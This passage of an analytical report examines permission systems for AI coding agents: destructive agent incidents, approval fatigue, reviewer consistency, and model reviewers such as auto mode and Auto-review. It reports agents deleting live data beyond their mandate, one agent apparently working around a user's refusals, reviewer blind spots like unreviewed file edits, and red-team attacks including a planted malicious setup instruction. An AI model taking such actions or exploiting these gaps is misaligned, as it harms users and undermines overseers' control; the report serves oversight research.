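One way to separate the three failures is to imagine fixing them one at a time.

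| Incident | A narrower permission | An enforced instruction | A second person's approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replit | Yes, with no access to live data | Yes, if the freeze had covered the database | Probably |
| Inbox | Yes, with read-only access | Yes | Unnecessary, as Yue herself would have refused |
| PocketOS | Yes, with a token that couldn't delete volumes | Only if the rule had covered more than Git | Only if the approver knew the volume held live data |
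| Kiro | Yes, on Amazon's account | Neither side mentions an instruction | Probably |

A narrower permission would have prevented the harm in each of these cases, but that is partly hindsight, and the table leaves out the useful work that the agent could no longer have done. Replit could separate its databases with little inconvenience to users, but an email assistant that can never delete anything is less useful.

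To enforce an instruction, someone has to turn it into a rule that a program can check. This is easy for "Ask before deleting any message" but harder for a freeze on all changes, because the agent may need to write temporary files just to answer a question.

How well a second approval works as a safeguard depends on what the approver knows. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A colleague asked to approve deleting a staging volume might have made the same assumption and agreed.

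### Why incidents give no rates

These four cases show how permissions fail, but not how often. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many agents had similar access and did no harm, and nobody has counted them. Public reports can also make such failures seem more or less common than they are. Yue's post drew close to 10 million views, which it probably wouldn't have if the agent had waited for her answer. People inside Amazon told a newspaper about the Kiro outage, and other companies may have had similar outages that nobody leaked.

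For the same reason, the incidents don't show whether agents are more dangerous than people with the same access. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but the reports of its reply include no figures for either group. Controlled tests can provide rates because researchers also record the harmless runs, as Qu and colleagues did across about 7,500 runs of four coding agents.

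## How carefully do people decide when an agent asks?

A permission prompt protects users only if they read it and understand what the agent is about to do. Anthropic has counted how Claude Code's users answer prompts and funded a large experiment on whether people notice dangerous ones. Two surveys have asked developers about their own habits. Together, these sources suggest that people often approve requests without much thought. The approval rate, which Anthropic cites repeatedly, is the weakest evidence for this.

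### What an approval rate can show

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Its *How we contain Claude across products* gave roughly the same figure in May, and the company reported 97% in August. Anthropic links these rates to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after many similar requests, and says the problem appeared within weeks.

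A careful person would also approve most requests, because most are harmless. Suppose an agent asks 1,000 times and 30 of the requests are dangerous. Someone who reads every request and refuses exactly those 30 has an approval rate of 97%. Someone who refuses 30 at random without reading any has the same approval rate, but would catch only about one of the dangerous requests. Model reviewers can also have high approval rates, which boredom wouldn't explain. The one in OpenAI's snapshot of Codex use allowed 99% of the requests it received.

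The rise from 93% to 97% is also ambiguous. Refusals fell by more than half, but there are several possible reasons. Users may have become less attentive, Claude may have proposed fewer bad actions, and the people answering prompts may have changed as others moved to auto mode.

Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they don't approve everything. But a plan contains many choices, and a user may reject it because they prefer a different design. A request to run the project's tests gives them much less to disagree with. The difference in rejection rates doesn't show whether users would notice a dangerous command.

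### One dangerous command per tester

Measuring how carefully people decide requires knowing which requests are dangerous. For a study published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

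The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). The false negative rates were about 86% for the testers and 11% for auto mode.

Anthropic also compared auto mode's decision on each command with the tester's. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
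| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Letting either a tester or auto mode stop a command would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than auto mode alone, so a second check by someone as inattentive as the average tester adds almost nothing. The testers refused 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Some commands may be harder for people and models to recognize as dangerous. Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constant prompting, but stressed that it would still have let 11% of the commands through.

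The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but part of the drop could have another cause if the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who had been clicking through fastest. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared.

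Fatigue within the session also can't explain why about 83% of testers approved the command when it came early. They may have brought the habit of approving from their ordinary work, failed to understand the command, or not cared much about a project that wasn't theirs.

### Does the result apply to real work?

The testers were not risking a colleague's branch or a customer database, and people protecting their own projects might read more closely. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual.

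Anthropic published these results in the same post as its figures on broad rules, and it has the same interest here in promoting auto mode. The post doesn't list the dangerous commands or describe the testers' experience, and it calls them professional testers in the text but developers in a chart caption. This matters because someone who can't read shell commands can't judge whether they are dangerous. The post also omits how many harmless commands the testers and auto mode refused during the study, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

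People did better in an independent experiment under very different conditions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 unpaid volunteers to judge 12 agent requests each, half of them unsafe. The 20 volunteers who saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action refused 45% of the unsafe requests and approved 92% of the harmless ones. An interface that spelled out the consequences raised the refusal rate for unsafe requests to 76%.

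These volunteers only had to review requests, and unsafe ones came up constantly. Anthropic's testers were trying to finish coding work and saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is closer to how developers use agents. The two experiments used different requests, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but the 13.6% figure does not establish the limit of what people can detect.

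Anthropic distinguishes careful review from approving actions out of habit. In March, it wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. In August, it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is reasonable if reviewers are much more attentive than the testers were, which probably requires giving reviewers fewer things to check.

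### What developers say they check

Salerno and colleagues' interviews and survey help explain what makes people stop and read. The researchers interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, then used the answers to write the survey. Of the 115 people who took it, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

According to Salerno and colleagues, 77% of these respondents looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. Some interviewees were more careful at work than on personal projects, as were 31% of survey respondents. Nearly everyone (98%) was more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, and 81% were more willing when the request had clear limits. These are sensible shortcuts for someone who can't investigate every command, although read-only access can still expose a password.

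Familiarity makes people less careful. A third of respondents said they paid less attention to permission requests over time, and the researchers think the true share is probably higher. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Others relaxed because the agent was working in a sandbox, which is a better reason if the sandbox can contain any damage.

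Deadlines and the volume of requests also discourage reading. One interviewee complained that having to click every 10 seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". Another found it exhausting to read and decide on each request.

Many respondents also described permissions they would never grant:

| Permission | Share who would never grant it |
| --- | --- |
| Access to sensitive data | 62% |
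| Access to email or other personal information | 59% |
| Root or sudo access, which gives control of the whole computer | 56% |
| Deletion | 23% |

Sixty-nine percent of people said they were less likely to grant permission to delete files, while far fewer said they would never allow deletion. Interviewees gave reasons for using their judgment about deletions. One asks the agent why something should be deleted and, if the reason is good, prefers to delete it personally. The same person relies on backups and Git to recover from mistakes.

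### Where self-reports and behavior diverge

The survey can't show whether people keep to these limits, because the researchers had no logs of what respondents approved. The self-reports are also not fully consistent. Some 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read permission requests carefully, while 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default.

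Some people may also be wrong about which permissions they have already granted. An agent with permission to run any Python script can usually read whatever files its user can read, unless a sandbox prevents it. A developer could sincerely refuse to share sensitive data and still have a saved rule that makes it available. Anthropic's figures on broad rules suggest that many Claude Code users are in this position, but those figures cover a different group of people, so they can't show how many of Salerno's respondents are.

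*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey that covered approval habits more directly. In August and September 2026, 203 developers answered questions about seven kinds of agent action, and 64% said they often approved at least one kind without close review. For individual kinds, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

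Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were hardly more careful about its actions. Among those who closely checked most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The tasks are different, since developers can reread finished code, but at a permission prompt they have to predict what a command will do, often while thinking about something else.

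Wu and colleagues also found that 70% of developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or bad practices involving agents often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. The survey was taken at a single point, so it can't show which came first, and the association doesn't establish that learning about incidents makes people careless. One of Salerno's interviewees became more cautious after reading "horror stories".

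Developers of higher-stakes systems didn't report closer review either. The 65 developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven kinds of action. This weakens the objection that Anthropic's testers did badly only because nothing was at stake for them.

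Wu and colleagues don't treat every quick approval as a mistake, since skipping close review can be reasonable for a familiar or low-risk action. They didn't ask about saved allow rules, which determine which requests a developer sees. A developer who has already allowed all the routine commands, for example, has more reason to read the remaining prompts.

### When reading the prompt isn't enough

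Even an attentive user may not be able to tell what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`. The command looks like a routine installation step, but approving it lets whatever code the script contains run. To make an informed decision, the user would have to read the script.

User review was a contributing factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31, a prompt didn't explain the effects of the action. A few reports involved both problems. The two are connected, because users who face hundreds of prompts they can't easily interpret have a strong reason to turn them off.

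Some users may supervise an agent by interrupting it instead of approving each action. Anthropic found that experienced users automatically approved actions about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted the agent more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. The Decoder doubts that experienced users step in much more often.

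Someone watching an agent can notice that it has misunderstood a task before it wastes an hour. Watching offers less protection against a single destructive command. PocketOS's data, for example, disappeared in nine seconds. People also seem to interrupt agents more often to redirect them than to prevent damage. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

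### What a repeated "yes" means

Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to assume that someone who keeps clicking "allow" wants the same answer applied in future. The person may be tired or trying to meet a deadline. This matters most for systems that update their policies automatically, since they could learn from a user's least careful answers. Even without saved rules, an earlier approval can lead a model reviewer to make mistakes. Anthropic found in March that the model reviewing actions in auto mode sometimes took approval of a similar action as consent to a new one.

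A refusal can be just as hard to interpret. One interviewee rejected several of Codex's requests while debugging, after which the agent stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee believed it had found a way around the refusals. It may have found an acceptable alternative, but the interviewee couldn't tell. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users specify whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach. For example, an agent told "do not read my passwords file" could still try to get the password another way, which "do not attempt anything that needs my password" would rule out.

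They also recommend that prompts show whether and how an action can be undone, with stronger warnings or an extra confirmation when recovery would be difficult. For the branch deletion, the prompt could state that the command affects the shared server and that no other copy of the branch is known to exist. The researchers base this advice on what practitioners told them and haven't tested whether it improves decisions. Extra confirmations could add to the fatigue they are meant to overcome, so they would have to be rare.

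Reducing the number of prompts probably helps, but it may not be enough. A reduction as large as the one from Anthropic's sandbox would cut a session's prompts from 50 to 8. If users then behaved like the testers early in their sessions, they would still miss about five in six dangerous commands. People might pay more attention if prompts were rare from the start, but Anthropic's study didn't test that.

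## Do like requests get like answers?

A permission system is arbitrary when it treats like requests differently. Figures on how many dangerous actions it lets through don't measure this, because a system can be careless, arbitrary or both. Someone who approves every request without reading it, for example, is careless but perfectly consistent.

### How to test for arbitrariness

To test whether like requests get like answers, researchers can give the same request to several reviewers who have the same rules and information, or to one reviewer repeatedly. They can also change an irrelevant detail in the request and see whether the answer changes.

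Twenty reviewers of the branch deletion might see the same instruction to "clean up old branches", the same command and the same list of branches. If twelve allow the command and eight block it, the outcome depends on who reviews it. Renaming a branch from "old-login" to "old-search" shouldn't change anyone's answer.

Repeating a request is easier with a model reviewer than with a person, who may remember their last answer. A model normally keeps no memory between separate calls, so a researcher can submit the same request a hundred times in an afternoon.

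### Why 92% agreement can mean very little

When reviewers approve nearly everything, they agree on most requests even if they choose which ones to refuse at random. Suppose two reviewers each approve 95% of the same 1,000 requests and give the same answer on 92% of them:

| | Second reviewer approves | Second reviewer refuses | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First reviewer approves | 910 | 40 | 950 |
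| First reviewer refuses | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

If each reviewer approved 95% of requests at random, both would approve 90.25% of them (0.95 × 0.95) and both would refuse 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05), so they would agree 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most agreement beyond chance that was possible. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Here it is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. The score is so low because the second reviewer approved 40 of the 50 requests that the first one refused, as the table shows.

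Kappa's own weakness is that it depends heavily on how common approvals are. If both reviewers approved only half of the requests, the same 92% agreement would give a kappa of 0.84. Kappa also counts a dispute over a temporary file the same as one over a live database. Anyone reporting a kappa for permission decisions should therefore publish the full table and describe the requests.

*Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* (Fischman 2014) shows that two judges' approval rates only set bounds on how often they disagree. The minimum is the difference between their approval rates. The maximum is the sum of their approval rates or the sum of their refusal rates, whichever is smaller. Two reviewers who each approve 95% of requests could therefore disagree on none or on as many as 10%.

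Agreement doesn't make decisions correct. Fischman imagines a court whose two judges decide every case wrongly in the same way. If a third judge joins and gets every case right, the court becomes less consistent but more accurate.

### Discretion in judging chatbot responses

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, from February 2025, offers a way to measure arbitrary discretion and applies it to people and models. However, they were choosing the better of two chatbot responses, not deciding whether to approve or block an agent's action.

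Its measure of arbitrariness covers only cases of consensus, where the principles leave no room for discretion. It scores each annotator (a person or model comparing the responses) by the share of these cases in which they chose the response the principles disfavor.

When principles conflict, the researchers count how often each one wins and convert the results into a ranking, much as chess ratings rank players. The "discrepancy" between two annotators is the share of principle pairs that their rankings put in opposite order, so 0% means identical rankings and 100% means reversed ones.

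The researchers applied 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", to two public collections of human choices, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. Principles conflicted in only 15% to 20% of the comparisons. The table gives some results, with HH-RLHF first in each cell. A reward model is trained on human choices to score responses.

| Annotator | Arbitrary choices | Discrepancy with people |
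| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 28.9% / 14.4% | Baseline |
| Llama-3 8B reward model | 21.8% / 13.6% | 14.3% / 15.9% |
| Llama-3 8B language model, fine-tuned | 67.3% / 50.3% | 71.2% / 51.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% / 6.9% | 36.6% / 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% / 7.7% | 52.8% / 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% / 0.9% | 35.1% / 25.1% |

A coin toss would produce arbitrary choices 50% of the time, so people did better than chance but still often went against the consensus. The reward model ranked the principles much as people did, but language models trained with reward models did not learn those rankings. Llama-3 did no better than a coin toss even before this training, which suggests that it handled the comparison task badly.

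GPT-4o's near-perfect score is an artifact, because the researchers used GPT-4o to decide which response each principle favored and so were largely comparing it with itself. This also affects the human figures. When a person went against the supposed consensus, GPT-4o may have misapplied a principle, or the person may have had a good reason that wasn't among the 21 principles. The 28.9% therefore measures disagreement with GPT-4o's reading of a particular list, and some unknown part of that disagreement is arbitrary.

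The paper's definition of arbitrariness also differs from the one that matters for permissions. An annotator who always chose the shorter response would often count as arbitrary, even though they treated like cases alike. The method could still be useful for permissions if someone wrote suitable principles, such as "protect what nobody can restore", and the model being tested wasn't also used to determine how those principles apply.

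### Personal preference is not inconsistency

Two people can give different answers to the same request for their own data without either being inconsistent. One may let any assistant read their calendar and the other may let none, each following a settled preference. That difference would be arbitrary if two administrators were applying one company policy to the same shared server, because their own tastes shouldn't affect the answer. It would also be arbitrary for one person to keep changing their answer to the same request for no reason.

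Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. (This is a different team from the Wu and colleagues who surveyed developers about approvals.) Each participant answered 20 questions about sharing data with tools such as a calendar or a banking service. For each question, they chose whether to share the data and whether to make that answer permanent or have the assistant ask again next time.

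Answers depended heavily on context. On average, participants chose "always share" 55.6% of the time for entertainment but only 22.2% for finance. Within a single domain, many people gave the same answer every time. About 85% either allowed everything or refused everything in entertainment, and a similar share did so for smart-home devices, compared with between 32% and 44% in shopping, finance and travel.

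The researchers call these preferences consistent, but they measured only whether a person gave similar answers about different kinds of data. They did not test whether the person would answer the same question the same way twice. Uniform answers can also reflect poor judgment, since someone who shares both their Social Security number and their savings goals counts as consistent. When participants' answers varied, they most often refused to share the number but shared the goals, which is sensible because the two carry different risks.

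People disagreed most about sensitive data. They were almost evenly split over account credentials but nearly unanimous about their music listening history. If each person owns the credentials, much of that split could reflect legitimate differences in preference.

The researchers' attempt to predict people's answers provides better evidence of settled preferences. Their system was right 85.1% of the time when it could use a person's earlier answers and those of people who had answered similarly. Without the person's earlier answers, its accuracy fell to 66.9%. Predicting "share" every time would have been right about 69% of the time, so nearly all the useful information came from what the person had already decided. But the test used only the "always" and "never" answers, leaving out the requests on which people wanted the assistant to ask again, where their preferences were probably least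 settled.

### The same phone request, different answers

For *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) collected 14,682 decisions from 307 smartphone users about whether well-known Android apps should have access to resources such as the camera or contacts. The participants also wrote short statements of their privacy preferences.

People often disagreed about the same request. More than three quarters of participants gave the same answer in only four of the 15 described scenarios that the researchers classed as matters of personal preference. GPT-4o matched individual users' decisions 70.42% of the time when it had their privacy statements and 66.49% when it didn't. The remaining mismatches could come from the model's mistakes, preferences that people left out of their statements, or people's own inconsistency.

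Some of the participants' first answers do not seem to have been firm. The researchers showed them 611 decisions in which GPT-4o had disagreed with them, along with its explanations, and they sided with the model 49% of the time. They were much more willing to do so when it had been stricter than they were, accepting 60% of its refusals but only 27% of its approvals. As Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge, the explanations may have been persuasive without being correct, but either way, the answers that participants abandoned are weak evidence of settled preferences.

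Participants with Android phones could also report the permissions they had granted on those phones. In 77% of the 472 cases where they had granted a permission, they also allowed it in the study, and in the other 23% they refused it. This could be inconsistency, but some participants may have granted the permission on their phone because they needed a particular feature at the time.

Differences between models are easier to interpret, because a model has no contacts or photos of its own to protect. The researchers gave six models the same instructions and requests, without any user's preferences. They judged six of the requests clearly unnecessary. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refused all six, GPT-4o and Mistral Medium 3 refused five, and Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 refused three. All the models allowed another six requests that were essential to the user's task.

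The same request got different answers depending on which model reviewed it. That difference is arbitrary to the user, unless they chose the model for its strictness. Six requests are too few to estimate a rate, however, and newer models may behave differently.

### How much do trained officials disagree?

Research on asylum provides far more data on human discretion than any study of permissions. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) examined how US officials decide whether people who fear persecution at home may stay. Asylum offices and immigration courts usually assign cases at random, so officials in the same building should get a similar mix. The researchers could therefore compare how often those officials granted asylum to applicants of the same nationality. Their data included 133,000 decisions by asylum officers and 140,000 by immigration judges.

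In Miami's immigration court, a Colombian asylum applicant had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another. In one regional asylum office, some officers granted asylum to none of their Chinese applicants, while others granted it to as many as 68%.

The gaps were still large a decade later. *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* (2016), from TRAC, a research center at Syracuse University, compared the strictest and most lenient judge in each court. The typical applicant faced a gap of 56.8 percentage points between the two. This comparison exaggerates the usual difference between two judges, especially in a large court. The gap was below 10 points in 12 of the 48 courts, and those courts tended to have fewer judges.

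Researchers disagree about whether differences between the cases could explain some of the gap between judges. TRAC argues that random assignment gives judges equivalent cases once each has decided enough of them, so any remaining gap must come from something else, such as the judges' own leanings. The US Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, used statistical controls but said it couldn't rule out differences in the cases because it had no measure of their merits.

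Fischman points out that assignment is random only within a court and period, and may not be random for detained applicants. He therefore looked at 2,593 claims by Chinese applicants in New York in 2003, leaving out claims first raised during deportation proceedings. Among judges with at least 50 of these cases, the share of successful claims still ranged from 2% to 89%. He calculated that two randomly chosen judges would disagree on 28.8% to 51.7% of cases. Imperfect random assignment might explain a few percentage points of difference in success rates, but it is hard to see how it could explain a range that wide.

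Judges who are equally strict can also disagree. Norris (2017), in *Judicial Errors*, studied refugee appeals in Canada's Federal Court, where a claimant must persuade two judges in turn. He used the second judge's decisions to estimate how reliable the first judge's were, and found that two judges with the same approval rate would disagree on an estimated 13.2% of cases. Because approvals were rare, a judge would reject an estimated 57.6% of the claims that an equally strict colleague approved. Together, those figures imply a kappa of roughly 0.35. They depend on a statistical model of how judges decide, so they are less direct than a count of disagreements.

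Norris also describes a 1974 experiment that avoided the dispute over case mix by giving 50 US judges identical cases. The judges proposed very different sentences, and habitually harsh or lenient judges accounted for only a small part of the variation. The cases were hypothetical, so the judges may have taken less care than they would in court.

### How strong is the case for agent permissions?

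Some decisions about agent permissions are probably arbitrary, but these studies don't show how many. If trained judges with time to hear evidence disagree this much, hurried developers probably disagree too. However, asylum cases often depend on whether an official believes the applicant's story, which is unusually hard to judge. Many permission requests, such as a request to run a project's tests, are much simpler, and almost any two reviewers would agree about them.

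The most direct evidence from agents themselves comes from Anthropic's experiment, where refusals fell during a session, although differences between the testers may explain part of the drop. A dangerous command is just as dangerous after fifty prompts as it is at the start. A prompt's design or a tool's label may also change people's answers without changing the risk.

When people approve actions on their own computers, their records can't show whether approvals differ because of arbitrary decisions, personal preferences or the work itself. Comparing users' approval rates would repeat the dispute over asylum cases, but without the random assignment that helps to resolve it. For model reviewers, the phone study shows that the choice of model can matter, but not how often one model contradicts itself on the same request.

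A vendor could test this by running a sample of past tool calls through its reviewer several times and asking several people to judge the same calls with the same project information. The sample would need plenty of borderline requests, such as the branch deletion, because almost everyone would agree on the routine ones.

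## How well does a model decide in place of a person?

Anthropic and OpenAI both let a model answer permission prompts in the user's place, and a model doesn't tire after fifty of them. How well it decides depends heavily on how clearly the user has said what the agent may do.

When Anthropic released Claude Code's auto mode in March 2026, only customers on its Team plan could use it. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026), an administrator also had to approve it first. Within eight months, auto mode became the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

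### How auto mode reaches a decision

The reviewer mainly checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder. Most actions never reach it, including reads, actions covered by a narrow allow rule, and edits inside the project, which the user can inspect later through version control.

As Anthropic described the system in March, the reviewer checks each of these actions once or twice. In the first check, it answers only "yes" or "no" to blocking the action, without reasoning, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it answers "no", the action runs. If it answers "yes", it reads the same material again and reasons before deciding. The two checks differ only in the final instruction, so the second can reuse most of the first one's computation.

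The reviewer doesn't see tool results or the agent's prose. When Anthropic tested including them, the reviewer got worse at catching overreach. When Anthropic also withheld the user's messages, the reviewer let the fewest dangerous actions through but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic has since given the reviewer some facts it couldn't otherwise get. For example, before running a command that might discard changes not yet recorded in Git, Claude Code now checks whether any exist and passes the result to the reviewer.

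Under its instructions, the reviewer should judge an action by its effect instead of its wording. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer should consider what the script does. It should also read "can we fix this?" as a question, not permission to make changes.

It then applies hard blocks, soft blocks, exceptions and explicit user intent, in the same order that settled the branch deletion. Companies and individual developers can add their own rules in ordinary prose, and Claude Code combines them. Anthropic points out in its documentation that a developer's exception can override a company's soft block, which administrators could easily miss. A company that wants to rule something out has to use a hard block or an ordinary deny rule.

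Agents can also delegate work to other agents. Inside the second agent's session, the first agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages, so any task would look authorized. Auto mode therefore reviews the task before the first agent hands it over, while it can still compare the task with the user's request.

### What happens after a block

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. As of November 2026, the reason in most sessions is just the name of the rule that matched, such as "Data Exfiltration". The user can open a list of blocked actions and mark one for retry.

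Auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. This limits how long an agent can keep trying to do something the reviewer won't allow, but it only works if somebody is there to answer. In March, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code would end an unattended run that reached either limit. By November, according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code instead refused the action and let the agent keep working.

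### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real tool calls from its own employees and on 52 real cases of overreach. The reviewer wrongly flagged 0.4% of the tool calls and missed 17% of the overreach cases, or about 9 of the 52. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send sensitive data to outsiders.

With only 52 cases, sampling error alone means the actual false negative rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also leave out any overreach that nobody noticed, because they came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward.

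In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly treated a related remark as consent to the action. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of changes proposed for shared code). The agent tries to force-push, which would overwrite the history on the server, and the reviewer treats the user's remark as permission. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no version that did more good than harm.

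To see what these rates mean, suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, 20 of them dangerous. The 20 is an assumption, because Anthropic doesn't say how common dangerous actions are.

| | Dangerous actions missed (of 20) | Harmless actions blocked (of 9,980) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First check alone | About 1 | About 850 |
| Both checks | About 3 | About 40 |

The second check lets through two more dangerous actions and avoids about 800 needless interruptions. Even so, around 40 of the 57 actions that auto mode blocks are harmless. A user who reviews the blocked actions will mostly find false alarms, and could get used to approving retries without much thought.

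By the same arithmetic, false positives alone could explain a figure in Anthropic's August post. The payroll company Gusto saw at least one block in about 10% of its sessions, which Anthropic calls evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". With a false positive rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless actions each would include a block. Gusto's reviewer may have stopped some dangerous actions, but we can't tell from this figure.

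### When the user leaves the limits unstated

Auto mode did much worse on instructions that outside researchers had deliberately made ambiguous. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 prompts about running and maintaining software systems. Each prompt made the user's goal clear but left open which things the agent could change, how far the effects could spread or how much risk was acceptable. The agent's attempts produced 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared auto mode's decision on each with a predetermined correct answer.

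Auto mode allowed 81.0% of the actions that it should have blocked, partly because 36.8% of all actions were edits to project files, which skip review. Such edits are usually harmless and easy to reverse, but an agent can sometimes use one to get the same result as running a command, without review. This gap mattered most in cleanup tasks, where the false negative rate reached 92.9%.

The reviewer also did badly on the 160 actions it checked. It blocked 29.7% of the dangerous ones and 31.9% of the acceptable ones, so a block was almost no indication that an action was dangerous. Making the reviewer stricter or more lenient wouldn't fix that, because it would mostly exchange one kind of error for the other.

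As Ji and colleagues note, these results are compatible with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic used cases that someone had already recognized as overreach, whereas the benchmark consists of deliberately borderline ones. Borderline cases are probably much rarer in ordinary coding, but everyday requests can produce them. "Clean up old branches", for example, makes the user's goal clear but not the limits. If all 20 dangerous actions in the earlier example were this ambiguous and reached the reviewer, it would miss about 14 instead of 3.

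The test dates from April, and Anthropic has since changed both the reviewer's rules and its default model, so the error rates may have fallen. The coverage gap remained in November, when edits inside the project still skipped review unless they changed a file on a protected list.

### The August comparison and the outside tests

In August, Anthropic compared real sessions with manual approval to sessions in auto mode. It used sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review, from users who had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also did better at every other level of severity.

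This is the closest thing to evidence about actual damage, but the percentages describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions three times as often, perhaps because blocked attempts look suspicious, auto mode would have more harmful sessions overall, since three times 2.4% is 7.2%. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates or the number of sessions. Users who chose auto mode may also have been doing different work.

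Two outside companies tested auto mode against attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the project. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught.

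Across all the attacks, including the ones Anthropic had seen, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, using 72 scenarios that it ran ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is little evidence of how well the reviewer works, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode, which has no reviewer.

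The same test shows the effect of OpenAI's reviewer more clearly. Attacks on Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review. The testers used their own browser connection for both companies' agents, which lacked the protections in the companies' browser extensions. OpenAI had also released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

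Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He imagined a software package whose ordinary-looking setup instructions tell the agent to fetch a second, malicious package. He said he couldn't see how any version of auto mode would protect against this attack.

### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI introduced its model reviewer, Auto-review, in April 2026. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that Codex stopped for a person about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. After the seven denials in OpenAI's snapshot, the agent found a safer approach in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

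Auto-review gets more information than Anthropic's reviewer. According to OpenAI's documentation, as of May 2026, it receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates and the relevant tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, although it rarely does. In the branch case, it could read the list the server returned and find a colleague's branch. This access also lets an attacker's planted text, or the agent's own justifications, reach the reviewer.

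A denial comes with an explanation and an instruction not to pursue the same result another way. Codex stops working on the user's latest message after three denials in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews. The user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse.

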